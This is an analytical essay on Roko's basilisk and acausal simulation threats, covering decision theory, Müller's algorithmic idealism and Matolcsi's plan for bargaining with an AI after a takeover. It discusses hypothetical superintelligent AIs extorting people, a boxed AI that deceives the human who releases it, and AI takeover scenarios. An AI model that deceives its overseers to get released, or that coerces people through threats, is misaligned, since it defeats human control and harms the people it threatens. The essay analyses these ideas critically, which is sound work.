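The physicist Markus Müller uses the mathematics of short descriptions to reach a different conclusion about copies. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), he thinks physics should begin by asking what a person will experience next, instead of what the world is like. He describes a person at a given moment as a "self state", an abstract pattern that might correspond to all the connections in their brain. The next self state is random, and its probabilities are those an ideal prediction method would give, based on the whole current pattern and the assumption that its regularities will continue.

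On this view you are the pattern that all your copies share, rather than something located in any one of them, and their number makes no difference. Müller therefore rejects the step from "most people are simulated" to "you are probably simulated". If your life so far has followed stable laws, you should expect it to keep following them, even if a trillion computers contain the same pattern and are about to do something strange with it. The $2^{40}$ copies in the earlier example would gain the simulator almost nothing.

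Müller says that starting a simulation doesn't create anyone, because the self states exist as mathematical structures in any case and the computer only represents them in our world. Suppose a woman called Charlie lives in a closed simulation, one that receives no information from outside. If somebody shuts it down, Charlie disappears from the screen, but she continues to experience her world because its simple laws are still the best explanation of her self state. Müller compares the simulation to a film, whose characters don't die when somebody destroys the reel.

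In one version of the theory, shutting down the computer does make a very small difference. Suppose the laws of Charlie's world take 500 bits to describe. Another way to describe her world is to give the laws of our universe and then the location of the computer, which might take 800 bits. Running the computer then adds $2^{-800}$ to the weight of $2^{-500}$ that her world already had, an increase of about one part in $10^{90}$.

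Müller's account of interference is stranger, and it matters more for the simulator's plan. Suppose that instead of shutting the simulation down, its owner puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, and the Charlie on the screen is astonished. Nothing in her past gave any reason to expect a rabbit, so Müller thinks the original Charlie most likely goes on living in a world without one. He calls the woman on the screen a "probabilistic changeling", who remembers Charlie's life and is just as conscious as Charlie was.

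A simulator that stepped in to reward or punish an approximate mind would be doing much the same as the owner with the rabbit. If Müller is right, somebody who had lived an ordinary life would have little reason to expect the reward or punishment, even if the simulator carried it out, because it would mostly happen to a changeling. Punishment would still harm a conscious being, but the threat of it would give the person it was meant to influence much less reason to respond.

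Müller's conclusions are strongest for closed simulations with simple laws. A simulator that generates microbes when somebody looks through a microscope, and edits memories when something goes wrong, constantly adds information from outside. He accepts that people can meaningfully count as being inside such a simulation, and says that the effect of shutting it down depends on how much information comes in.

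He presents algorithmic idealism as a framework that could take several mathematical forms. So far he has published one preliminary version, in which he has proved some of these claims. Accepting the framework also requires people to give up the idea that they are fundamentally parts of an external world. Most of the reasons for accepting it come from unsolved puzzles in physics and philosophy. Anyone who keeps the ordinary view can still say that Charlie's life ends when her computer stops.

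## Why a simulator would carry out the plan once it exists

The simulator in Oslo can run its simulations only after the engineers have switched it on, so it seems to gain nothing by running them. Roko's readers made this objection to threats, but it also applies to rewards, because a mind that has promised a reward could save resources by not giving it.

The simulator could still hope to influence people in other worlds who haven't decided whether to create it. But once the approximate minds have chosen, it would learn little more about possible creators by rewarding or punishing those minds, and the creators would never see it happen.

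### The cost condition

Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the plan raises the share of relevant worlds that contain a mind like the simulator. Let $V$ be the value the simulator puts on going from none of these worlds to all of them, and $C$ the cost of the simulations and of any rewards or punishments. The simulator has reason to carry out the plan only if

$$\Delta V > C$$

The simulator must value the gain in worlds more than the part of its own universe that the simulations would use up. The questioner stated this condition in a later essay, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which they have since withdrawn.

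The simulations could take up a tiny part of the simulator's resources. If the simulator controlled 100 billion stars like the Sun and set aside one planet as heavy as Jupiter for its computer, it would use about one part in $10^{14}$ of its matter. If it values each world by the resources it can use there, the plan would be worthwhile if it increased the number of worlds with such a mind by more than one part in $10^{14}$. So it isn't enough to object that the simulations would waste resources.

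The size of $\Delta$ matters more. For each world that already contains the simulator, the plan adds roughly

$$w \times h \times (a-b) \times r$$

worlds, where:

- $w$ is the number of worlds with a possible creator whose decision is still open, for each world that has the simulator (premise 6).
- $h$ is the share of those creators who think about the argument and take seriously that they might be approximate minds (premises 1 to 4).
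- $a$ and $b$ are, as before, the probabilities that such a creator expects the plan if the simulator does and doesn't carry it out (premise 5).
- $r$ is the increase in a creator's chance of building such a mind that comes from expecting this (premises 5 and 8).

Suppose $w$ is 1, $h$ is one in a thousand, $a-b$ is one in a million and $r$ is one in ten. The product is $10^{-10}$, which is ten thousand times the threshold, so the simulator should go ahead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how small the factors could be if all of them were positive. If $a$ equals $b$, the product is zero and the simulator has no reason to run the simulations. If people react to the prospect of such a mind by refusing to build it, $r$ is negative and the plan makes the mind's creation less likely.

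### Choosing a policy for every world

The simulator could avoid the timing problem by choosing its policy as though it didn't yet know which world it was in. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how this works. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

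$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars on average. Once you have seen tails, paying just makes you $100 poorer. Updateless decision theory recommends paying anyway, because of what the policy was worth before the toss.

For a simulator that reasons this way, finding itself in Oslo is like seeing tails. It has to give up resources in this world, and the benefit comes in worlds where somebody is still deciding whether to create it. It would also keep to the policy after the approximate minds had chosen, when their treatment no longer gave it any evidence. This answers the timing problem, provided that possible creators can tell what the simulator would do. The predictor pays out on heads because it can tell who would have paid on tails, and if it paid out by guesswork, even an updateless reasoner would keep the $100.

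*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* also suggests that the simulator could save resources by carrying out the plan only in universes with some improbable random feature. If it did so in one universe in a thousand, the average resources used and the average number of approximate minds would both fall a thousandfold. If approximate minds had outnumbered possible creators by a million to one, they would still outnumber them by a thousand to one. A possible creator's credence in being simulated would fall only from 99.9999% to 99.9%, so the simulator would save resources with little loss of incentive. If the two groups had been equal in number, that credence would fall from 50% to about 0.1%, and most of the incentive would disappear. In either case, the restriction wouldn't help a human tell whether the simulator keeps to its policy.

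Stuart Armstrong, in a 2017 post on LessWrong, objects that a mind can't adopt a policy before it exists. Someone who hears about the coin before the toss has a reason to become a person who pays, but someone who first hears about it after tails doesn't. A mind that is just starting to think is in the second position, because it already knows that it was created. Armstrong imagines being told that there was an even chance you would have been born with radically different and stupid values. He argues that you gain nothing by serving those values now in return for what that other version of you would have done for yours.

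Armstrong makes an exception for minds that care about real worlds in which they never existed. The simulator in the LessWrong argument is such a mind, because it wants to exist in a larger share of worlds. His objection therefore counts against a simulator that wants to secure its own past, but not against one that wants more minds like itself elsewhere. He says the latter would be engaging in ordinary acausal trade, which still requires someone at the other end to respond to what it does.

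In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have a child. The man is sure a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. Under the theory, he should therefore have the child. Schwarz finds this absurd and counts it against the theory.

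A simulator that spent resources on simulations because its own existence depended on the policy would be in a similar position to this man. But the comparison fails even for someone who accepts what the theory recommends, because the father and the son used the same procedure to answer the same question. The engineers in Oslo were deciding whether to build a machine, presumably without working through the machine's later decision about simulations.

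### Whether a causal reasoner would change its mind

A causal decision theorist can see that it would make more money if it were someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it may change itself to become one. According to Armstrong's LessWrong post, it would then take one box only if the predictor studied it after the change. If the reasoner changes on Monday and the predictor studies it on Tuesday, the change causes the predictor to put the million in the box, so the reasoner takes one box. If the predictor studied it on Sunday, the change came too late to affect the prediction, so the reasoner still takes both.

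One answer in the LessWrong thread applied this to the simulator. The questioner expected acausal extortion to be instrumentally convergent, meaning minds with very different goals would all find it useful. The other participant replied that a causal reasoner would adopt such policies only for dealings that began after it adopted them. The simulator's plan involves no such dealings, since the simulator can't cause anything in its past or in another universe.

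The questioner had two replies. A mind might already have learned a non-causal theory by the time it became superintelligent, and would then have no reason to go back. Or it might start as a causal reasoner and then realise that switching could let it exist in a larger share of possible worlds. The other participant objected that learning about a theory isn't the same as adopting it, and that causal reasoners don't think about possible worlds in this way. This is a good answer to the second reply, because a causal reasoner would see no benefit in a switch that caused nothing elsewhere.

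The first reply remains possible, because nobody knows which decision theory a powerful mind would begin with. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no clear pressure towards non-causal theories. He is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but points out that causal reasoners can commit themselves in advance and that some learning algorithms evidently favour causal behaviour in problems like it. He also knows of no neutral measure by which taking one box does better, since each theory does best by its own standard. These points count against assuming that powerful minds would converge on a non-causal theory, but some might still have one, and Premise 7 requires a simulator that does.

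### The cheaper course

Even a simulator with a suitable decision theory would prefer to get the benefit without paying for it. If $B$ is the benefit it gets when possible creators expect it to carry out the plan, its choice looks like this:

| | Creators expect it to carry out the plan | Creators don't expect it |
|---|---|---|
| It carries out the plan | $B-C$ | $-C$ |
| It doesn't | $B$ | $0$ |

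In either column, the simulator is better off by $C$ if it does nothing. It has a reason to carry out the plan only if what it does is linked to what creators expect.

Yudkowsky made this point about Roko's basilisk in a 2014 comment quoted on LessWrong. He began with the timing problem, but accepted that his own decision theory might get around it. His main objection was that a threatening mind would much rather have people believe the threat than use any resources to carry it out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both want to cooperate still need strong knowledge of each other, or one of them can pretend to cooperate and then defect. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. He said there were further obstacles but withheld them in case somebody found a way around them, so nobody else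 can assess them.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares imagines a human who has a powerful mind locked in a box. The mind only wants paperclips, but it offers the human half the universe in return for its release. The human partly understands its code and puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That makes the offer worth a quarter of the universe on average, so the human opens the box. Ages later, the mind asks itself whether the human would have done anything differently if it had planned to cheat. The human was guessing, and a mind that meant to cheat would have done its best to look honest. The human would therefore have opened the box anyway, so the mind keeps everything.

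The possible creator is in a worse position than Soares's human because it has no code to study. Raemon, the moderator who wrote the LessWrong post about worrying less, argues that a specific, conditional deal with such a mind would require simulating it in great detail, and that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count. A participant in the thread recalled somebody asking Soares whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below one in $10^{24}$, and Soares saying flatly that it could. That would be far below the threshold of one in $10^{14}$, but the participant didn't report any calculation supporting his answer.

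Soares allows for an exception. A mind might keep its word to people who can't check on it if it mostly deals with others who can check and will treat it according to how it behaved. A simulator might then carry out its plan to impress its peers. But Soares doubts that many powerful minds would refuse to deal with one that had cheated someone so easy to cheat.

The questioner thought that a detailed model might not be needed. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that most of a superintelligent mind is irrelevant to this one decision, and that a human can follow the relevant part. The mind could imitate the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of itself and then ignore the result, but according to the essay, the human would then have been wrong to think the reasoning sound.

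The human may well have been mistaken about the simulator. Suppose a tenant expects to get her deposit back because landlords who keep deposits lose tenants. That is usually correct, but this landlord is about to sell the building and leave the business. Simple reasoning like hers works if nothing it leaves out would change the landlord's decision, and she can't know that without finding out more about the landlord. A possible creator knows even less about the simulator than the tenant knows about her landlord.

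The essay puts the burden of proof on those who say that such a mind would not carry out its threats, because the harm would be so severe. But severity only magnifies whatever difference a person's choice makes, and doesn't show that the choice makes a difference or in which direction. Defenders of premise 7 need to give a reason to think that $a$ is greater than $b$, and so far nobody has given a good one. The essay also describes it as notable that no single objection convinces everybody. This would matter more if the plan could work with one factor at zero. Because the factors are multiplied together, critics can disagree about which one is zero and still be right that the product is zero.

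Distressed newcomers regularly bring such worries to LessWrong. Raemon doubts that more argument helps them, and expects sleep, exercise, time with friends or a good therapist to help more.

### Refusing threats

Possible creators who ignore all threats don't have to work out whether the simulator is bluffing. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended taking part in every beneficial acausal trade and ignoring all acausal blackmail. If possible creators did this, threats would not make them any more likely to build the simulator ($r$ would be zero), so the simulator would have no reason to make any. One participant in the thread likewise described acausal extortion as a choice, since people create the incentive for it by giving in to it.

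The questioner doubted that everybody always has this choice, and adds in their essay that someone might hear about the policy too late to be sure that it works. Schwarz's example of ordinary blackmail gives this worry some support. A blackmailer can ruin you by revealing something you did, but will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, and you know you will never face anything like this again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

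Even if Schwarz is right, a possible creator is in a different position from the person in his example, who knows that the blackmailer exists and what the blackmailer wants. A possible creator has received no demand and has only an argument that somebody might make one. Since the threat didn't arrive at any particular moment, it is hard to see when it would have become too late to refuse.

Refusing doesn't guarantee that nobody will make threats. DiGiovanni, writing about bargaining between advanced AIs, notes that people who commit to rejecting unfair demands often assume that the other side will adapt. But they have deliberately made their own policy independent of the other side's, and the other side may do the same. Each would then be like a driver in a game of Chicken who refuses to swerve and expects the other to. A stubborn or badly mistaken simulator might punish approximate minds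 who refused, even though it would gain nothing. Complying offers no guarantee either, since a simulator that can save resources by bluffing about punishments can also save them by breaking its promises.

Yudkowsky's policy allows beneficial trades, so it wouldn't stop a simulator that only offered rewards. Possible creators might prefer such an offer to a threat, but they still couldn't tell whether the simulator would reward anyone. The simulator would therefore have no more reason to spend resources on rewards than on punishments.

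## Many possible simulators with opposed aims

Even if a simulator carried out its plan, another simulator might reward people for doing the opposite. Premise 8 requires that such opposed incentives don't cancel out. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to Pascal's wager.

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even if one doubts that he exists. A believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and loses only finite pleasures if he does not. The many-gods objection is that there could be a god who rewards honest doubters and rejects anyone who believed for the sake of the reward. Doubt then also has some chance of an infinite reward, and since any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, the wager no longer favours belief.

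The objection is weaker against a simulator because a simulator has finite resources. Suppose one simulator offers 100 happy years for building something and another offers 100 happy years for not building it. If the first is twice as likely to exist, the incentives don't cancel. Someone who uses the objection here has to argue that the opposed possibilities are about equal in likelihood and stakes.

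Several people in the LessWrong thread thought the simulators' opposed aims were balanced, or at least that nobody could tell. One of them argued that if a mind might punish people for trying to prevent its existence, another might equally punish them for failing to prevent that one, or for wasting time on such thoughts. Yet another might reward the same thoughts with coupons for unlimited free ice cream. Another participant added that a small change to a story about such a mind can reverse what it wants, so nobody can work out the overall balance. The questioner answered that physicists get useful results by adding up infinitely many possible paths of a particle. But physicists have an equation for what each path contributes, and nobody has one for possible simulators.

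### Goals that encourage their own creation

A 2026 LessWrong essay gives a reason to think the possibilities don't balance. People have an incentive to create a mind that rewards them for doing so and to avoid creating one that punishes them for it, so minds that reward their creators should be more common.

Chain letters work this way. A letter with instructions to send out five copies will turn up in more mailboxes than one with instructions to burn it. Somebody who knows only that the next letter contains instructions can reasonably guess that they will be to make copies.

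The difference in numbers may be very small. Suppose creators would otherwise build a million minds of each kind, and the incentives change these numbers by one part in a thousand. There would then be 1,001,000 self-encouraging minds and 999,000 self-discouraging ones, a difference of about 0.2%. The difference would be large only if creators responded strongly to the incentives. Premises 1 to 7 are about whether creators have any reason to respond, so using the claim to support those premises would be circular.

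The essay then compares a self-encouraging mind that simulates the people of its own past, as in the usual story of the basilisk, with one that simulates a whole range of people who might create such a mind. If the mind simulates only its own past, the people of one planet can protect themselves by agreeing not to build it. They face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they understand each other fairly well, and building such a mind takes so many steps that nobody could easily do it alone. If the mind simulates a whole range of people, an agreement on one planet doesn't protect them, because its builders may live anywhere in reality, including places that no signal from the planet can reach. The essay concludes that minds that simulate a range of people are harder to prevent and so more likely to exist.

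According to the essay, one planet's refusal wouldn't spread to others because people in different worlds have no good reason to expect their decisions to match. This is a good point about prevention, but it also counts against the plan, because compliance wouldn't spread either. People would then have only the selfish reason to comply, that they might be approximate minds, and this depends on somebody elsewhere having already built the simulator. Whether people have that reason therefore depends on whether they expect others to build such minds. It is stable for everyone to expect this and also stable for nobody to, and the essay doesn't show that people are in the first situation.

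The essay also argues that mild incentives would be more common than extreme ones. People work harder for something they think is good, and an idea that makes its audience miserable is hard to discuss or organise around. Most creators probably care at least slightly about strangers and would rather build something that treats them well. Long punishments also take more computation. One of 100,000 years takes about 1,000 times as much as one of 100 years, so a simulator with a fixed budget could threaten 1,000 times as many minds with the shorter one. The essay suggests that most people would probably prefer a 0.05% chance of the longer punishment to a 50% chance of the shorter one, although both average 50 years. If so, the shorter threat gives them a stronger reason to comply.

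This last argument works only while people think they are unlikely to be simulated. Once approximate minds far outnumber possible creators, a simulator gains almost nothing by running more of them. The arguments about motivation and kindness don't have this limit, and they give some reason to expect that any simulator of this kind would be less frightening than the one in Roko's story.

### Two rival simulators

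Suppose there might be two simulators, Red and Blue, each of which wants people to build minds like itself. Both are self-encouraging. A person can help Red, help Blue or build nothing. The table gives the person's expected points from each choice, where a standard reward adds 10 points and a standard penalty subtracts 10.

| Chance of being in Red's or Blue's simulation | How they treat people | Help Red | Help Blue | Build nothing |
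|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each | Reward their own helpers, penalise the rival's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red 2%, Blue 1% | The same | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 1% each | The same, but Blue's rewards and penalties are three times as large | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 1% each | Reward their own helpers, penalise nobody | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 1% each | Penalise everyone who doesn't help them, reward nobody | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

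The incentives cancel completely only in the top row. A difference in probability or in stakes gives the person a reason to prefer one simulator to the other. In the last two rows, the person has no reason to prefer Red to Blue but still has a reason to build something. Rivalry between the simulators is therefore not enough to justify ignoring both.

A third simulator, Green, that wants people to build nothing would restore the balance. If Green is also 1% likely and gives 10 points to those who build nothing, all three choices in the fourth row are worth 0.1. If it instead penalises everyone who builds something, all three in the last row are worth −0.2. The essay's claim implies that minds like Green should be rarer, since their incentives discourage people from creating them. But the claim doesn't help anyone choose between Red and Blue, because both encourage their own creation. Minds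 like Green may also exist for other reasons. A mind that already exists might not want competitors, or might care about the people a created being would displace.

A person would also need to know which actions help which simulator. Take the second row, where Red is twice as likely as Blue, and suppose that an attempt to help Red has a 51% chance of helping Red and a 49% chance of helping Blue. The value of the attempt falls from 0.1 to

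$$0.51 \times 0.1 - 0.49 \times 0.1 = 0.002$$

One participant in the thread doubted that people know even this much about how their actions affect which minds come to exist. (In the fourth row such ignorance makes no difference, because both simulators reward any help they get.)

The questioner thought rivals might cooperate. If one mind wants to fill the universe with spherical water planets, another is unlikely to want the exact opposite, so most minds that don't care about people might agree to act as one. They would all benefit from existing in more worlds. But minds can be rivals without having opposite goals, since one that wants water planets and one that wants paperclips both need the same matter. To act as one, they would have to agree on who gets which worlds without ever communicating. The participant replied that such minds are probably as different from each other as from minds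 that care about people, and that minds with roughly human values might even be the largest single group. Neither the questioner nor the participant had evidence about how common each kind of mind is.

Some simulators may not reward or punish anyone. According to *Our Reality*, a LessWrong post, we are probably in a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of a powerful mind with a pointless goal. This mind expects to meet rivals built by other species as it expands through space. It simulates many species that are about to build such minds, to find out what the rivals will want and how heavily to arm itself. It only watches until people either lose control to a mind they built or can no longer build one, and then it ends or restarts the simulation.

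An observer of this kind can make people more confident of being simulated without giving them any reason to help it. If nine in ten simulated people were in its simulations, a person certain of being simulated would have only a 10% chance of being in a simulation where the choice brought a reward. *Our Reality* also lists reasons its thesis may be false. For example, powerful minds might be able to predict each other without simulations, or an efficient simulation might contain no conscious observers. The paper's thesis is no better established than the LessWrong argument, but it describes a motive that doesn't depend on influencing anybody.

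### Three estimates

The participant who put the chance of being revived and punished at about one in ten billion listed five things that would all have to happen:

- Somebody records enough of the person's brain to reconstruct it.
- The future mind thinks that simulating the person is worthwhile.
- It is so angry about what the person did that it prefers punishment to anything else it could get from the simulation.
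- It acts on anger or some other motive that serves no goal, since the person can no longer affect anything.
- No other powerful mind has a better use for the resources and stops it.

The participant didn't give separate probabilities. If the five conditions are independent and equally likely, each has a chance of 1%, because

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

The margin of error, a factor of a hundred either way, corresponds to a range of about 0.4% to 2.5% for each of the five figures. None of these values is extreme, and the estimate is tiny mainly because it is the product of five of them.

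The questioner, who thought a person's response could change the odds by more than one in 1,000 or even one in 100, rejected most of the conditions because a simulator would not need brain records and could punish people to achieve a goal, without being angry. If the three conditions about records and anger are dropped and the other two stay at 1%, the result is one in 10,000. The questioner also suggested that there might be no other powerful minds to intervene, and dropping that condition too makes the result one in 100. The two could therefore agree on how likely each condition is and still differ by a factor of a hundred million, because they disagree about which conditions are necessary.

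The questioner's shorter list, however, omits requirements that also have probabilities below 100%. A simulator without brain records has to cover unknown people, and it can influence possible creators only if their choices are linked to what it does. The questioner's number is also a difference between two probabilities, which can be zero even when both are high. If a person has a 1% chance of punishment whatever they do, the threat gives them no reason to choose one action over another. To get a difference of one in 1,000, the questioner has to assume that opposed simulators leave a substantial imbalance.

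A third participant argued that no information passes between a person and a simulator, so each has to guess at the other from among at least $10^{100}$ possible beings, and more realistically $10^{10^{20}}$. The participant concluded that, with so many possibilities, the expected gain would not justify spending even an attojoule of energy (a billionth of a billionth of a joule) on thinking about the other.

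This assumes that all possible beings are equally likely. The questioner also objected that a simulator might treat everyone who had thought about the argument as equivalent. Similarly, a person doesn't need to identify a particular simulator if most of them want the same thing. One side can win a national election easily even though any one voter makes almost no difference.

Suppose there are $10^{100}$ equally likely simulators with equal stakes, and each wants people either to build something or to build nothing. If each preference is as random as a coin toss, the larger side will typically lead by around $10^{50}$ simulators. That is only one part in $10^{50}$ of the total, so a person could ignore it. But if 50.05% want people to build something, they lead by one part in a thousand, which is about the questioner's figure. The number of possible simulators therefore doesn't settle the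 matter, because even a very slight shared tendency would outweigh the random differences, and nobody has measured such a tendency. The essay's claim about self-encouraging goals gives a reason to expect a tendency in one direction, but it doesn't establish how strong that tendency is, and other considerations might favor the opposite direction.

### Norms shared by many civilizations

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about acausal cooperation, thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on deals with particular minds. He thinks that if many civilizations reason about one another, what nearly all of them would accept matters more. He calls this acausal normalcy and compares working it out to moral philosophy.

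Critch argues that civilizations wouldn't need to simulate each other to reach such agreements. A written argument can avoid the endless nesting of mutual simulations, as a result called Payor's Lemma shows. Let $x$ be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm, and let $\Box x$ mean that $x$ is provable. Suppose everyone keeps the norm as soon as they can prove that $x$ would be true if it were provable. In symbols, this policy is

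$$\Box(\Box x \to x) \to x$$

Given the policy, it follows that everyone keeps the norm:

1. If $x$ is true, then "if $x$ is provable, $x$ is true" is also true.
2. So a proof of $x$ would also give a proof of "if $x$ is provable, $x$ is true".
3. Under the policy, a proof of that statement is enough for everyone to keep the norm. So if $x$ is provable, $x$ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 have now proved the statement in quotation marks.
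5. By the policy, everyone therefore keeps the norm, so $x$ is true.

The proof is short, but it depends on people being able to rely on each other's policies. Civilizations that have never met would have to guess each other's policies. Critch's case is strongest for simple norms that many civilizations could discover independently.

His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. On a larger scale, a civilization should get some form of consent before filling another's surroundings with copies of itself. A simulator would probably break this norm by pressuring strangers into building minds like itself. If enough powerful minds upheld the norm, there would be fewer such simulators, and perhaps some minds like Green that reward people for refusing.

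Critch postpones a full argument that boundaries are so widely important, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey such norms automatically. A commenter pointed out that the more powerful a mind is, the less it may gain from cooperating. The questioner also worried that superintelligences might protect only each other and treat people the way people treat microbes when they wash their hands. It is therefore uncertain how many simulators would follow the norm. But Critch's approach has an advantage over one-to-one deals, because anyone can consider whether a norm is reasonable without first guessing what one particular mind in another universe wants.

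### Humans as simulators

People might one day run simulations for a purpose opposed to that of the LessWrong simulator. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that humanity use them to protect people in worlds where an AI has taken over. If humans succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, they would simulate many societies that are about to build a superintelligence. Whenever an AI took over in a simulation, the humans outside would watch it. An AI that left people free on Earth, and changed its own code so that it would never harm them, would get ten real planets. It would have to make the change before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. An AI that harmed people would get at most a computer to run on.

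An AI that took over in an unsimulated world couldn't tell that it was unsimulated. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and gives probability $p$ to being in one of these simulations. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't, so it should spare the Earth when

$$10p > 1-p$$

that is, when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Leaving people alive might also slow the AI down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies unreachable. Other civilizations might take territory in the meantime, so Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose up to one part in 100 million of its resources from a year's delay. He thinks people would readily offer up to one part in ten million of theirs. Again the reward is ten times the loss, so for an AI that weighs worlds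 by how common they are, the offer is worth accepting if humanity succeeds in more than one in eleven of the relevant worlds. If humanity succeeded in only one in a thousand, it would have to offer about one part in 100,000.

In the comments on the post, Nate Soares argued that success could be far rarer. If it took 75 lucky quantum events, each with an even chance, the successful branches would have a weight of $2^{-75}$, or about one in $4\times10^{22}$. Even if civilizations in those branches gave up everything they owned, they could hardly get one star in the other branches in return. Matolcsi replied that civilizations roughly similar to ours could make the same offer, including ones whose histories had diverged from ours much earlier.

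The proposal faces a version of the many-gods objection. An AI might think of so many possible simulators with different wishes that it ignores them all. Matolcsi accepts that this could happen but doubts that many of them would seem as likely as a successful humanity. One commenter suggested that AIs that had won could run their own simulations to reassure younger AIs that they needn't spare anyone. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would take far more resources than the simulations, and that AIs would find it hard to offer more than people would. Many people would give up ten distant planets to save the Earth, whereas a mind that only wants paperclips wouldn't give up ten planets for one. This is a good reason to expect humanity to offer more than that kind of mind, but not more than a mind with a special interest in the Earth.

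Soares also objected that the survivors couldn't know which civilizations had failed. They could simulate plausible ones, but most of those might never have existed. He compared the real ones to thin, wiggly curves drawn on a disk, where it is easy to pick a random point but hard to pick only points on the curves. The survivors would then spend most of their resources on AIs that matched no real AI.

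Soares withdrew this objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi. The survivors could look for alien species in their own part of the universe and wait until one was about to build a dangerous AI. That species would be a real example, so the survivors wouldn't have to guess what real examples are like. Soares also accepted that invented civilizations could work if they were convincing enough. As long as no AI can tell whether its world is real or invented, AIs as a group end up with more if they all accept the offer, so each has a reason to accept.

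Another commenter thought that part of the objection still held. If most invented worlds exist nowhere outside a simulation, a perfect reasoner might find itself in a world that no simulator would have invented, and could conclude that it was real. Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence this way, but thought it hardly mattered if the survivors could use real aliens. He still thought the scheme was more accurately described as aliens trading to keep people alive, and expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

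The LessWrong simulator could also watch real species nearby, but this might give it little evidence about possible creators in other universes. Matolcsi hopes that an AI would read his post and take it as evidence that civilizations like ours make such offers. Possible creators have no comparable evidence about what a simulator in another universe would reward.
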